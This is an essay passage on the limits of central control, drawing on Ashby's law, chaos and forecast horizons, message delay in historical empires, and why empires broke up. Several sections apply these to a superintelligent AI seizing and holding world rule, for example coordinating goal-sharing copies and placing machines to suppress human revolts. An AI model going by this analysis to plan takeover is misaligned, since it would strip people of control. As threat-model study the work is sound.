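The resources needed for control could grow faster than that if responses in different places had to be coordinated. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam extend Ashby's law to cover such coordination by measuring complexity separately at each scale, from single parts to the whole system. Under the extended law, a system needs at least as much complexity at each scale as its environment demands at that scale.

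Twelve workers who each make a yes-or-no choice independently have 12 bits of variety, but no action involves more than one person. If they form three teams of four, and each team acts as a unit, they have 3 bits of variety, and each action has the strength of four people. If all twelve act together, they have 1 bit, and their action has the strength of twelve. *The Inherent Instability of Disordered Systems* (2018) describes this trade-off between coordination and flexibility, and concludes that central control produces large-scale action but reduces complexity at smaller scales.

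The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam concludes that a hierarchy's coordinated behaviour cannot be more complex than the person at the top can handle. Suppose an organisation's divisions coordinate only by following the head's orders, and she can choose among a thousand plans. The organisation then has at most a thousand coordinated behaviours, whether she commands a hundred people or a billion.

Any single controller faces this limit, but the limit is higher for a controller that can handle more. A superintelligence could choose among far more plans than a president can. If copies that shared its goals ran the divisions, it could also safely let them coordinate directly.

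Few events need a coordinated response from the whole world. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) gives the example of raindrops hitting a surface, which a large structure does not need to respond to because they cause only small fluctuations. Similarly, a ruler might ignore a quarrel between two neighbours. Coordination is difficult when many places need different but compatible responses. If a major port closes, for example, hundreds of factories have to find new suppliers without all turning to the same one.

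### The forecast horizon

Ignoring small events is safe only if they stay small. In a chaotic system they do not, because errors in the controller's knowledge grow exponentially. If an error starts at δ and grows at a rate L, its size after a time t is δe^(Lt). A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the largest the controller can tolerate, which happens after

T = (1/L) × ln(Δ/δ)

The system's characteristic time, 1/L, is the time in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast horizon by only about seven characteristic times (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9), or about a week if the characteristic time is a day.

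Uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the disks on the board, according to Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. An error the size of an atom therefore becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. By the same arithmetic, a player who knew the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces, and measuring it a million times more precisely would add only about nine more.

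Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that any mind that obeys the laws of physics is limited in what it can predict, however much computing power it has. Measurements are never perfect, and quantum uncertainty would remain even with perfect instruments. They put the limit for weather forecasts at about ten days, after which simulations do worse than historical averages.

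The formula may even overstate how far ahead a controller can predict. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* describes a paper in which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some fluids have a prediction horizon that no reduction in the initial error can extend. This can happen if errors at smaller scales grow faster. If one refinement adds a day to the forecast, the next adds half a day, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds two days. An AI might also overestimate how far ahead it can predict. Selz and Craig found that small errors grow much more slowly in AI weather models than in the real atmosphere, according to Eos, an earth science magazine.

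Chaos may also make people partly unpredictable. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence of chaos in single neurons and small networks, usually with characteristic times of less than a second. In one experiment, the retina responded regularly to slow flashes of light but chaotically to more than 15 a second. The evidence for the brain as a whole is weaker, because researchers disagree about whether its normal electrical activity is chaotic or just noisy. The evidence for societies is weaker still, and traffic is the clearest example.

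If the brain amplifies tiny uncertainties, an AI could not control someone by simulating their brain and testing what to say. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) also rejects stories in which an AI sets off a long chain of events by changing someone's tone of voice and ends up with factories able to kill everyone, since no intelligence could foresee each link.

A ruler rarely needs to know what one person will do. Suppose each of a million people has a 1 per cent chance of refusing to pay a tax, and they decide independently. The ruler can expect about 10,000 refusals and will almost always get between 9,700 and 10,300. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, but in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. A tax revolt could be one of these, since people who see their neighbours refuse may refuse too.

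### Planning years ahead

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman use the forecast horizon to argue against AI takeover. They reason that beyond some point a brilliant planner does no better than one using simple rules, so superior intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy. They expect AI to be much more valuable as an engineer than as a chief executive. A power-seeking AI with long-term goals, they add, would also face humans with their own AI engineers and advisers.

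Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information were the key to leadership, top executives would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average. Their evidence includes scores from Swedish army entrance examinations, in which heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Doctors scored higher, at 1.2.

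AI Impacts replies that executives may also need charisma, so companies might accept a lower score to get it. In the same Swedish data, scores rose with company size, from 5.8 on the test's scale for heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees to 6.2 for those with 25 to 249 and 6.7 for those with 250 or more. Intelligence may therefore help most where the decisions are largest. A comparison among Swedish men also cannot show how much a mind far outside the human range would gain.

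Barak and Edelman add that long-term planning is hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, 37 per cent of plans with 100 steps reach the end, but only about one in 23,000 plans with 1,000 steps does. With the longer plans, the learner hardly ever sees a success to learn from. Trainers can reduce this problem by rewarding progress along the way, when they can recognise it.

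Barak and Edelman give a good reason to doubt elaborate master plans, but a larger weakness in the argument is that an agent can win a long struggle without planning far ahead. An agent that foresees nothing beyond the current week, but has a 60 per cent chance of winning each week's contest, has about a 98 per cent chance of winning the majority of 101 independent contests. Its opponents would have to match its short-term skill, and AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

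### Correcting errors instead of predicting them

A controller can also watch what happens and adjust. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, critics objected that skilled players excel at a game they supposedly cannot predict. These players catch the ball with the flippers, aim for ramps that return it to them, and avoid the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. One critic quoted the writer Gwern's claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball.

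The same discussion gives the example of fusion reactors, whose plasmas would disperse in milliseconds without control. Their control systems are fast, though not especially clever. Speed, accurate prediction and powerful intervention can partly substitute for one another, so a controller that reacts quickly needs less foresight.

A controller must keep monitoring a chaotic system to regulate it. If each correction reduces the error to δ, and corrections come at intervals of τ, the error grows to δe^(Lτ) between corrections. With a characteristic time (1/L) of one day, daily corrections limit the error to about 2.7 times δ, while weekly corrections let it reach about 1,100 times δ. According to AI Impacts, a controller would have to adjust its inputs every day to steer the weather. To control a chaotic brain completely, it would have to intervene more than once a second, possibly at the scale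 of atoms.

Each correction must also suit the disturbance. Changing the tax rate, for example, cannot cancel a disturbance inside someone's brain. A controller needs sensors and machines in every place where dangerous errors can begin, and by Ashby's law those machines need enough different responses to match the disturbances they face. Some errors also leave no time for correction, such as the release of a deadly virus that can spread before anyone notices it.

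Sometimes it is easier to reduce the harm from an unpredictable event than to control the event. One critic suggested that a controller that could not steer hurricanes could change taxes and insurance decades in advance so that fewer people lived on exposed coasts. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity. That is right about chaos in general, because an agent can choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable details, and its opponents face the same limits on prediction.

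### Local regulators and fewer disturbances

A single controller also doesn't have to choose every correction. If a hundred buildings each have cold, mild or hot weather, about 5 × 10^47 combinations are possible. A central regulator that treated each combination as a separate problem could never list them all, but a hundred thermostats with three settings each can produce the right combination, each without any information about the other buildings.

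Giving each building its own thermostat works until the buildings affect one another. If they share a power supply and every thermostat turns on the cooling during a heatwave, the supply may fail. Unless the thermostats can coordinate, somebody has to decide which buildings go without, and Bar-Yam's limit applies again. Coordinating takes time and messages. A fixed power allowance for each building would avoid most of that, but it wastes power whenever one building needs more and another has some to spare.

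A controller can also reduce the number of disturbances it faces. In the earlier example, a regulator with 64 responses to 1,024 disturbances could obtain 16 times as many responses, or it could prevent all but 64 of the disturbances. For example, a government that bans private aircraft no longer has to distinguish a harmless flight from an attack.

Bans need enforcement, however, and people invent new ways around them, which are disturbances too. Bans also do nothing about earthquakes or new diseases. The ruler loses whatever people would have produced and discovered if left free, although this matters less to a ruler with machines to do its work.

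## Message delay and the control of distant subordinates

Local regulators can handle most small disturbances, but somebody has to settle conflicts between their needs. If that is a ruler in a distant capital, he has to hear about the conflict and send back a decision, and both messages take time. For most of history, messages rarely travelled faster than a horse or a ship.

### The control loop

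A ruler controls a distant place through a loop: a report travels in, he makes a decision, and an order travels out. If the place is a distance D away and messages travel at a speed v, then

round trip = 2D/v

A ruler's order is useful only if it arrives before the situation has changed too much for the order to fit. If messages travel at speed v and the situation changes in a time t, he can give useful orders only within a distance of vt/2, even if he decides at once, because the news has to reach him and his order has to travel back.

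Message delay limits a ruler's control over events that move quickly compared with messages, but hardly affects his control over slower ones. Suppose a besieged town has food for 60 days, and its commander asks the ruler whether to surrender. If couriers travel 50 miles a day, the answer arrives before the food runs out only if the ruler is within 1,500 miles. Couriers twice as fast would double that distance and quadruple the area he could control. But if the commander asks where to build a road, and the right answer stays the same for ten years, the original couriers could bring a useful reply from 90,000 miles away, more than three times the Earth's circumference.

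A ruler can avoid waiting for messages to travel back and forth by giving a commander instructions in advance, such as an order to surrender if no help has come after 50 days. This works as long as the ruler can foresee which circumstances will matter. Ten yes-or-no circumstances can combine in 1,024 ways, and he will not write an order for each. He can instead state a general aim and let the commander work out how to pursue it, but then the commander has power of his own and may use it for his own benefit.

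Trading companies relied heavily on written instructions. In *(Un)principled Agents*, Ruderman and van Waijenburg studied 292 letters of instruction that the Royal African Company, an English slave-trading company, issued for its ships after losing its monopoly in 1698. The letters could not solve the company's problem with disloyal agents, which worsened as private traders arrived on the West African coast.

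### Roman and Mongol couriers

*The speed of the Roman Imperial post* (Ramsay, 1925) cites an estimate that ordinary Roman couriers covered about 50 Roman miles (74 kilometres) a day. The route from Rome to Alexandria, mostly by land, was 2,730 miles plus two days at sea. At that rate, a letter took about 57 days, and an emperor who wrote to Egypt waited nearly four months for a reply. Another scholar thought couriers could make the journey overland in 22 or 23 days, which would cut the wait to about six and a half weeks. Ships were often quicker in summer, but sailing was safe only from late May to mid-September.

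Urgent messages went much faster. Relay teams could cover 170 miles a day, according to Biblical Archaeology Society's *Ancient Life*. But Ramsay argued that, for most purposes, the post was meant to ensure that messages arrived within a predictable time. This predictability also helped the emperor know when a missing report meant trouble.

The emperor Augustus accepted a slower post so that he could question his messengers. He first had runners pass messages from one to the next, then switched to couriers who made the whole journey by carriage. History of Information notes that this made the Roman post slower than the Persian relays on which he had modelled it. But when a follow-up question to Alexandria took another four months, a slower messenger who could answer it on arrival might save time overall.

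The Mongols used relays of messengers across an empire larger than Rome's. Marco Polo wrote that the fastest messengers covered 200 to 250 miles a day. At 200 miles a day, sending a message 4,000 miles and getting a reply would take 40 days, compared with 160 days at the ordinary Roman rate of 50 miles a day. Even if Marco Polo exaggerated, the Mongols had some of the fastest long-distance communication of any empire before the telegraph, and their empire still split up over the succession.

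### Orders that Spanish officials did not carry out

In the seventeenth century, messages took three to five years to make the round trip between Madrid and Manila, according to *Manila and their agents in the court*. An exchange with Lima could take a year or more, because messages had to cross the Atlantic, travel overland across Panama and then go by sea down the Pacific coast. If a Spanish governor asked Madrid how to respond to an attack, the fighting would be over before the answer arrived.

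The Crown therefore gave viceroys and governors wide powers, and local people found ways to speak for themselves at court. Manila sent deputies across the world with power of attorney, who, like Augustus's couriers, could answer questions on the spot. In the eighteenth century, the king sent José de Gálvez to Mexico to reform its government in person, but each exchange of letters still took weeks or months, according to the University of Texas Libraries' *Lines of Communication*.

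Spanish officials could also lawfully set an order aside by answering *obedezco pero no cumplo*, "I obey but I do not comply". *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española* (Phelan, 2018, translated from a 1960 article) traces the formula to the Roman legal idea that a prince cannot will an injustice. An official who used it recognised the king's authority but postponed the order until the king had learned of something he might not know. The official had to justify himself at once to the Council of the Indies, which governed the colonies from Spain and could change the order or send it again.

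He could then object again. If an exchange took a year, two objections would delay the order by at least two years. Officials sometimes hoped that the Council would eventually drop the matter.

Phelan's main example comes from Mexico, where an epidemic between 1576 and 1579 killed a large part of the Indigenous population, whose forced labour helped to feed the cities. Royal decrees of 1601 and 1609 would have greatly reduced that labour. The viceroys and the Audiencia, a high court that also advised them, suspended the decrees because they expected famine in the cities. On a major question, the king's subordinates had put the cities' food supply ahead of his aim of protecting the workers.

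*The King's Living Image*, a Not Even Past review of a book by the historian Alejandro Cañeque, rejects the popular view that the formula showed contempt for the law. Phelan likewise stresses that officials used it at their own risk. An official who misjudged what the Council would tolerate could lose his post or go to prison.

The Crown also kept several sources of information. Viceroys, judges, treasury officials and bishops could all write to the Council, and their powers overlapped, so each had reason to report the others' failings. The Crown examined officials through a review at the end of their terms, the *residencia*, and through inspections called *visitas*. Because its laws often contradicted one another, it could usually find one that an official had broken. Punishing officials afterwards does not require fast messages, and an official who knows he will have to answer for his decisions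 has a reason to guess what the king would want and do it without asking.

Phelan credits the bureaucracy and the Church with keeping the Spanish empire stable for three centuries without much reliance on military force. That stability is strong evidence that a ruler can keep an empire without being able to respond to events as they happen. But *Negotiation, Networks, Linkages* distinguishes dominion over an empire from effective control of it, and adds that distance and the leeway officials took for themselves weakened royal policy. Spain held Mexico for centuries even though many royal orders there were not carried out.

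### Captains who traded for themselves

The English East India Company, which received a monopoly on England's trade with Asia in 1600, had to manage people who wanted to get rich at its expense. *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) traces 4,572 of its voyages using ships' logs and other records. Employees in Asia were often 6,000 miles, or six to eight months, from any central authority, so an answer to a report took at least a year to arrive.

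The directors wanted ships to load goods and return promptly, but many captains stayed in Asia and used the Company's ships to trade between its ports on their own account. The Company had given up this local trade by 1680. It allowed officers cargo space for private goods between Asian ports, partly to keep men in dangerous and badly paid jobs, and this gave them a reason to stay longer. When ships missed the season for sailing round the Cape of Good Hope, the Company had to pay their owners for the delay. These payments probably took up to 36 per cent of a season's profits.

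Employees had to swear oaths and post bonds that they would lose if they broke the Company's rules. Edward Barlow, first mate of the *Delight* in 1682, wrote that he had to do both, and left it to "their own consciences" to judge how people had kept their oaths. He later became a private trader himself.

Delay also made punishment a weaker deterrent. Between 15 and 20 per cent of the Company's employees died each sailing season. If punishment came two seasons after an offence, only 64 to 72 per cent of offenders would live to face it, even if the Company caught them all. In the loyalty condition pL > G, a penalty that arrives years later therefore counts for less than the same penalty imposed immediately.

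Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, found that salaries and bonds did little to enforce the Company's contracts with its employees, but that letting them trade for themselves and dismissing those who served it badly helped. An employee with a profitable private business in India had much more to lose than his salary, so the Company could make dismissal a serious threat without watching him every day. Permission to trade privately, which encouraged captains to delay their voyages, could therefore help to keep other employees loyal.

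The Dutch East India Company tried to reduce message delays by setting up a headquarters in Asia, at Batavia (now Jakarta). Batavia was close enough to supervise the traders, but the company still had to supervise Batavia's officials from the Netherlands. Erikson and Bearman report that these officials siphoned off profits, protected existing business instead of looking for new markets, and failed to pursue direct trade with China.

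English captains connected markets that had previously had little contact, which gave the Company better information about prices and more reliable supplies. Erikson and Bearman argue that this helped it overtake the Dutch, although the directors had not planned it and kept trying to stop the captains. The captains' disobedience was therefore a loss of control, even if it made the Company richer.

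The directors regained control in the late eighteenth century. By then the Company had won territory and revenue in India, and in the 1780s it reformed the sale of captaincies. Competition had also made private trade less profitable. The Company's messages still travelled by sailing ship, so shorter delays cannot explain the improvement.

### What the telegraph changed

Until 28 July 1866, steamships took 7 to 15 days to carry news across the Atlantic. The first lasting transatlantic telegraph cut this to about a day. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, measured the effect using daily cotton prices in New York and Liverpool, and exports between them, for a year before and a year after the connection.

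Before the transatlantic telegraph, merchants bought cotton in New York without knowing what it would fetch in Liverpool. LSE Business Review's *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (2018) describes a time when demand rose in Britain, but New York prices didn't react until a steamship brought the news on 9 October. After the telegraph, the gap between the two cities' prices became smaller and steadier, and average exports rose. Exports also varied more, because merchants could respond to changes in demand.

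Other things changed in the year after the American Civil War, but two of Steinwender's findings make it hard to attribute the narrowing of the gap to anything but faster news. Before the cable, the gap was narrower when ships happened to arrive quickly, and it widened again when the cable temporarily failed.

Steinwender estimated the gain at 8 per cent of the annual value of American cotton exports, about three quarters of it from steadier price differences. The price gap fell by as much as it would have if a tariff of about 7 per cent had been abolished. The estimate omits later benefits, such as the growth of futures trading. Even so, 8 per cent is a moderate gain from cutting the delay to about a tenth, partly because merchants already allowed for old news in their forecasts and partly because the cotton still had to cross the ocean by ship.

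These figures cover traders who made their own decisions, so they do not measure how much more obedient colonial governors became once London could reach them quickly. Decades after the telegraph was introduced, the governors in Xu's study still performed worse under ministers who were friendly to them, until London changed how it appointed governors.

Steamships had already cut the journey between Britain and India to about a month by 1870, when submarine cables allowed telegrams to arrive within hours. The British Empire kept growing for another half-century, but India became independent in 1947 and most of Britain's African colonies followed by the late 1960s, even though London could by then telephone its governors. Nearly instant messages were therefore not enough to hold the empire together, though it might have broken up sooner if messages had stayed slow.

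### Delay for a faster mind

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. A signal therefore needs about 0.1 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth and 0.2 seconds for the round trip, although real cables follow longer routes. For human purposes the loop is almost instant. But for a mind that thought a million times faster than a human, 0.2 seconds would allow as much thinking as a person does in 2.3 days. (The factor of a million is only an assumption. At a thousand, the wait would be equivalent to just over three minutes.)

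If an AI thought a million times faster than a human, copies of it on opposite sides of the Earth would communicate more like people writing letters than like parts of one brain. A hundred exchanges would take 20 seconds, or about 230 days of their thinking time. To get a reply within what seemed like a second, they would have to be within about 100 metres of each other.

Whether the delay matters depends on how quickly the situation changes, and armies, factories and human rivals would still operate at physical speeds. In 0.2 seconds, a walking soldier covers about 30 centimetres, an airliner about 50 metres, and a long-range missile travelling at 7 kilometres a second about 1.4 kilometres. A person takes roughly as long to react to a flash of light. In the 57 days that an ordinary Roman courier took to reach Rome from Alexandria, an army marching 15 miles a day could cover more than 850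 miles. Human rebels would therefore gain almost nothing from the AI's delay, while the AI would have days to think between their moves.

Moving machines would take much longer than sending them orders. At 900 kilometres an hour, an aircraft needs about 22 hours to reach the far side of the Earth. As with the cotton, faster messages would not shorten that part of the delay. To stop a revolt within minutes, an AI would need machines nearby before the revolt began. A larger territory would need more machines, but if their number grew only in proportion to area, the cost per square kilometre would stay the same.

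Delay could matter more in a conflict with another AI, because an attack on a computer system can succeed within milliseconds. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the examples of trading programs located near an exchange and drones that must respond within milliseconds in combat. Rivals could also cut cables or jam radio signals, which would force local copies to act alone for much longer than 0.2 seconds.

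The AI would have to delegate, as Madrid did. If it delegated to copies of itself that shared its goals, they would have no reason to exploit their freedom, but two of them might each request the same reserve aircraft before hearing from the other.

Delay would become a serious limit for any ruler only with settlement beyond the Earth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give 4.3 to 21 minutes as the round-trip time for a signal to Mars, but light takes roughly that long one way, so a reply takes about twice as long. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, and a reply from there would take at least eight and a half years. That is longer than officials in Madrid waited to hear from Manila, and it could not be shortened because no signal can travel faster than light.

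## How empires broke up

Rome, Spain and the Mongols all ruled large territories with slow messages, and all eventually lost those territories. Inferring that a world empire would do the same requires evidence on how long empires lasted, why they ended, and whether the same causes could end an AI's rule.

### How long empires lasted

In *Size and Duration of Empires*, the political scientist Rein Taagepera (1978) measured the areas of more than 100 states on maps in historical atlases, using an instrument that gives the area inside an outline. He expected errors of about 10 per cent. He measured area rather than power because nobody can measure the power of an ancient state.

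Most empires grew and shrank gradually, so their start and end dates depend partly on definition. *Size and Duration of Empires Growth-Decline Curves, 3000 to 600 B.C.* (Taagepera, 1978), a companion paper on the earliest empires, measures an empire's duration from the year it first reached 80 per cent of its stable maximum size to the year it first fell to 50 per cent. The stable maximum leaves out most of the land that an empire held only briefly. By this measure, Egypt's New Empire lasted 500 years, from around 1500 BC to around 1000 BC.

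Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, found that 78 major states that had run their full course stayed above half their peak size for a median of 130 years. Only 16 lasted 300 years or more. He found no trend in these durations over 5,000 years, although communications and administration improved enormously in that time.

States that expanded slowly tended to last longer, though the correlation is weak. The average duration was roughly 25√R years, where R is the number of years a state took to grow from 20 to 80 per cent of its maximum size. By this formula, a state that took 25 years to grow would last about 125 years, and one that took a century would last about 250.

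How long empires lasted did not seem to be correlated with their size. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, because if size itself made empires break up, we would expect the largest to have broken up soonest. The result isn't conclusive, because unusually capable governments may have built empires that were both large and durable, even if size shortened the life of each one.

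### A constant risk or a rising one

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, used Taagepera's data on 41 empires from 3000 BC to AD 600 and found that their lifespans fit an exponential distribution. This is the pattern that results when the risk of ending is the same every year, however old the empire is. The chance of surviving t years is then

S(t) = e^(−t/m)

where m is the average lifespan, about 220 years in his sample. The yearly risk is 1/m, or roughly one in 220.

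Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires. Their average lifespan was 298 years, with a standard deviation of 310. In an exponential distribution these two numbers are equal, so the match is a sign of constant risk. The two averages have the following implications:

| Average lifespan | Survives 100 years | Survives 500 years | Survives 1,000 years |
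|---|---|---|---|
| 220 years (Arbesman) | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 298 years (Ciliberti) | 71% | 19% | 3% |

If an empire's risk of ending is the same every year, one that has lasted 500 years has the same chance of surviving another century as a new one. To give an empire a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, a ruler would have to cut the yearly risk from one in 220 to about one in 9,500.

The ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues reached a different result in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). Among the 324 premodern states they examined, the risk of ending rose over the first two centuries and then levelled off. A second database of 291 political units showed the same pattern, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). States therefore age much less than people, whose risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, according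 to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), and keeps doubling into old age. Because the risk for states levels off, a few can last for millennia.

Arbesman's 41 empires are too few to rule out a modest rise in risk. Ciliberti's larger sample passed a standard statistical test for an exponential distribution, but he took the average from the same data he tested, which makes the test easier to pass. Scheffer's result could be due to missing records. Historians are more likely to have lost all trace of a state that lasted ten years than of one that lasted two hundred, and missing short-lived states would make young states look safer than they were.

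If some states were strong and others weak, the weak ones would fall first, so the average risk among the survivors would decline with age even if no state became stronger. Scheffer's colleagues found that the risk rose instead, which is some evidence that states do weaken with age. They suggest growing inequality, conflict within the elite and damage to farmland as possible reasons, but their data do not show which of these was responsible.

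### What counts as an ending

These figures depend on what researchers count as the end of an empire. The 324 states come from a database, described by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, that now covers more than 440. One version uses the dates that historians generally accept, and a stricter version counts a state as ended only if it lost its independence for more than 25 years. The Centre warns that many of the endings were not collapses, and that the database does not yet separate disasters from changes in the ruling elite.

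Taagepera treats two empires in the same place as one unless the gap between them is longer than 30 per cent of the first one's lifespan. Egypt's Old Empire lasted 500 years and the gap after it about 270, or 54 per cent, so the Middle Empire counts as a new one. By the same rule, the Qing dynasty and the People's Republic of China are a single state, as are tsarist Russia, the Soviet Union and the Russian Federation. In Ciliberti's data, every Chinese dynasty is a separate empire, but Rome and Byzantium are one empire that lasted more than a thousand years.

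A study can reasonably count either the fall of a ruler or the breakup of a territory as the end of an empire, but the two counts answer different questions. If a general overthrows an emperor and rules the same territory, the emperor's rule has ended but the territory is still under one government. Such an ending suggests that a world ruler could lose his throne, but not that the world would split into separate states. Samples that mix the two kinds of ending therefore overstate how often large realms broke up.

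### Overstretch

Conquest often pays at first, because a conqueror takes the richest land within reach and plunder covers the cost of the war. Later conquests tend to be poorer and more remote, but each still needs a garrison. Suppose five provinces yield 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units a year, and each garrison costs 4. The realm collects 30 and spends 20, so it can easily afford to keep the fifth province, even though that province loses 2 a year. If the realm's neighbours then become stronger and each garrison has to grow until it costs 7, the realm spends 35 and still collects 30. It is now overstretched, meaning that its commitments cost more to defend than its resources can sustain.

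Giving up the poorest province would balance the budget, with revenue and spending both at 28 units. But that province may shield a richer one, and retreat may encourage other enemies to attack. Rulers have often preferred to borrow, raise taxes or put less silver in their coins, all of which can damage the economy they need to fund the next war.

Wars on several fronts make matters worse. A single reserve army can protect many frontiers if enemies attack one at a time. Suppose each frontier has a 10 per cent chance of a major war in any year. A realm with four frontiers will then face two or more wars at once in about 5 per cent of years, and a realm with eight in about 19 per cent. A realm's enemies may also choose to attack together.

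The historian Paul Kennedy made overstretch famous in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which covers the five centuries after 1500. He argued that military power follows economic strength. A leading state takes on commitments while it is rich. Other economies then grow faster, and the state has to spend more of its income on meeting the same commitments. That leaves less for investment, so it falls further behind. The Habsburgs, one of his main cases, fought the French, the Ottomans, the Dutch and the German Protestants, often several at once. He warned that the United States faced a similar danger.

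Critics disputed both Kennedy's history and his forecast. In *Bound to Lead* (1990), the political scientist Joseph Nye argued that America's share of the world economy had fallen mostly because other countries were recovering from the Second World War. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, while the American economy grew strongly for the rest of the decade. Kennedy himself wrote in 2002 that he was astonished by how cheaply the United States maintained its military lead. In *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (2014), the economic historians Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth reconstructed the accounts of the Habsburg king Philip II of Spain and concluded that his debts were sustainable for most of his reign, although he stopped payments to his bankers four times.

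Overstretch is also easy to diagnose after an empire has fallen. Predicting a fall requires knowing how much the state can afford to spend on defence, which depends on its size but also on how rich it is, how well it collects taxes and how strong its enemies are.

### The later Roman Empire

Rome's early conquests paid very well. After it defeated Macedon in 168 BC, its treasury was so full that it stopped collecting the direct tax on Roman citizens in Italy. But by the time of Augustus, the geographer Strabo argued that Britain was not worth taking. He wrote that collecting tribute there would require at least a legion and some cavalry, which would cost as much as the tribute brought in. The emperor Claudius invaded anyway in AD 43. Britain eventually needed three legions, and in the second century the historian Appian wrote that even the part the Romans held was not profitable.

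The empire could afford unprofitable provinces while its neighbours were weak or divided. In the third century it faced the new Sasanian dynasty in Persia and larger groups of enemies beyond the Rhine and the Danube. The Goths killed one emperor in battle in 251, and the Persians captured another in 260. To pay their soldiers, emperors kept reducing the silver content of their coins, which fell from nearly 100 per cent under Augustus to less than 5 per cent by about 270.

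One emperor could not be on every frontier, so other men had to command large armies, and many of them claimed the throne. For more than a decade, separate rulers held Gaul and Britain, and for a few years the city of Palmyra controlled much of the East. The emperor Aurelian recovered these territories by 274, but he gave up Dacia, a costly province north of the Danube. His successors enlarged the army, raised taxes and divided the empire between two or more emperors.

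These reforms worked for about a century. The western half then lost provinces to invaders, and every loss reduced the taxes that paid for defending the rest. When the Vandals captured Carthage in 439, the western government lost its richest source of revenue. In 444 the emperor Valentinian III admitted in a law that he could not raise enough to feed and clothe his soldiers. The last emperor in Italy fell in 476.

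Rome's fall fits the pattern of overstretch except in its timing. Rome made its last big conquests under Trajan, who died in 117, and the West fell more than 350 years later. The empire's territory had hardly grown in between, but its enemies had become much stronger, as the historian Peter Heather stresses in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005). The eastern half had the same tax system and the same kind of bureaucracy, but with richer provinces and a capital that was hard to besiege, it survived for nearly another thousand years. Rome is therefore a good example of commitments outgrowing resources, but its rivals raised the cost of those commitments more than its size did.

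Most empires were still large when they collapsed, whereas gradual overstretch would suggest that they shrank slowly first. Ciliberti estimated each empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered, a crude measure that counts Luxembourg and Russia equally. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they collapsed. Longer-lived empires did shrink in the last fifth of their lives, but they were still large at the end. Ciliberti suspects that rare outside shocks, such as invasions, caused the collapses.

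*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits the areas of several empires to a smooth curve that rises and then falls, and suggests that universal constraints govern their life cycles. But any empire that grew and later lost its land follows this pattern, so the curve can fit well even if no law made the empire fall.

### Disputed successions

When Alexander the Great died in Babylon in 323 BC, his heirs were a half-brother considered unfit to rule and a son who was not yet born. His generals made both of them kings and divided the provinces among themselves, which gave each general his own soldiers and taxes. Perdiccas, who governed for the kings, tried to hold the empire together until his own officers murdered him. Antigonus came closest to reuniting it but died in battle against the other generals in 301 BC. By then both kings had been murdered. Three large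 kingdoms eventually replaced the empire.

By custom, each son of a Frankish king expected a share of his father's lands, and in 806 Charlemagne planned to split his empire among three of his sons. It stayed whole after he died in 814 only because two of the three had died first. The surviving son, Louis the Pious, left three sons, who fought a civil war and divided the empire at Verdun in 843. By Taagepera's measurements, the empire covered 1.2 million square kilometres at Charlemagne's death, and the largest piece in 843 covered 0.35 million. Charles the Fat inherited nearly all the pieces in the 880s, but his nobles deposed him and the parts separated for good.

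The Mongols had no fixed rule of succession, and an assembly of princes and commanders chose each great khan. After Möngke died in 1259, his brothers Kublai and Ariq Böke each held an assembly that proclaimed him great khan. Kublai won the war in 1264, but by then the khans in Russia, Persia and Central Asia were effectively independent, and two of them were fighting each other. The parts kept conquering new land, and Taagepera's figures for the whole empire rise from 20 million square kilometres in 1260 to 24 million in 1309. He dates the final break-up to 1310, but one could equally say that the empire ended fifty years earlier, while its territory was still growing.

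No outside enemy forced any of these divisions. A disputed succession is more likely to split a large empire than a small kingdom, because each claimant can hold a region big enough to survive as a separate state. England, for example, remained one kingdom after the Wars of the Roses.

Successions were also frequent. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow* reports that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911 ended at a constant rate, half of them within ten years. The average reign was therefore about 14 years. If successions came that often and each had a one in 20 chance of breaking up the realm, half of all realms would break up within about 195 years. Succession alone could therefore produce lifespans like those in the samples, although nobody has shown that it did.

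Better succession rules reduced the risk that a monarch would be deposed. In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs of 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Rebels and rivals deposed monarchs less often in states with primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits, than in other states. A monarch without a clear heir gives his nobles a reason to prepare for a struggle before he dies. But an heir may tire of waiting and overthrow him. An eldest son is usually young enough to wait for his father to die, while a brother close to the king's age may not outlive him.

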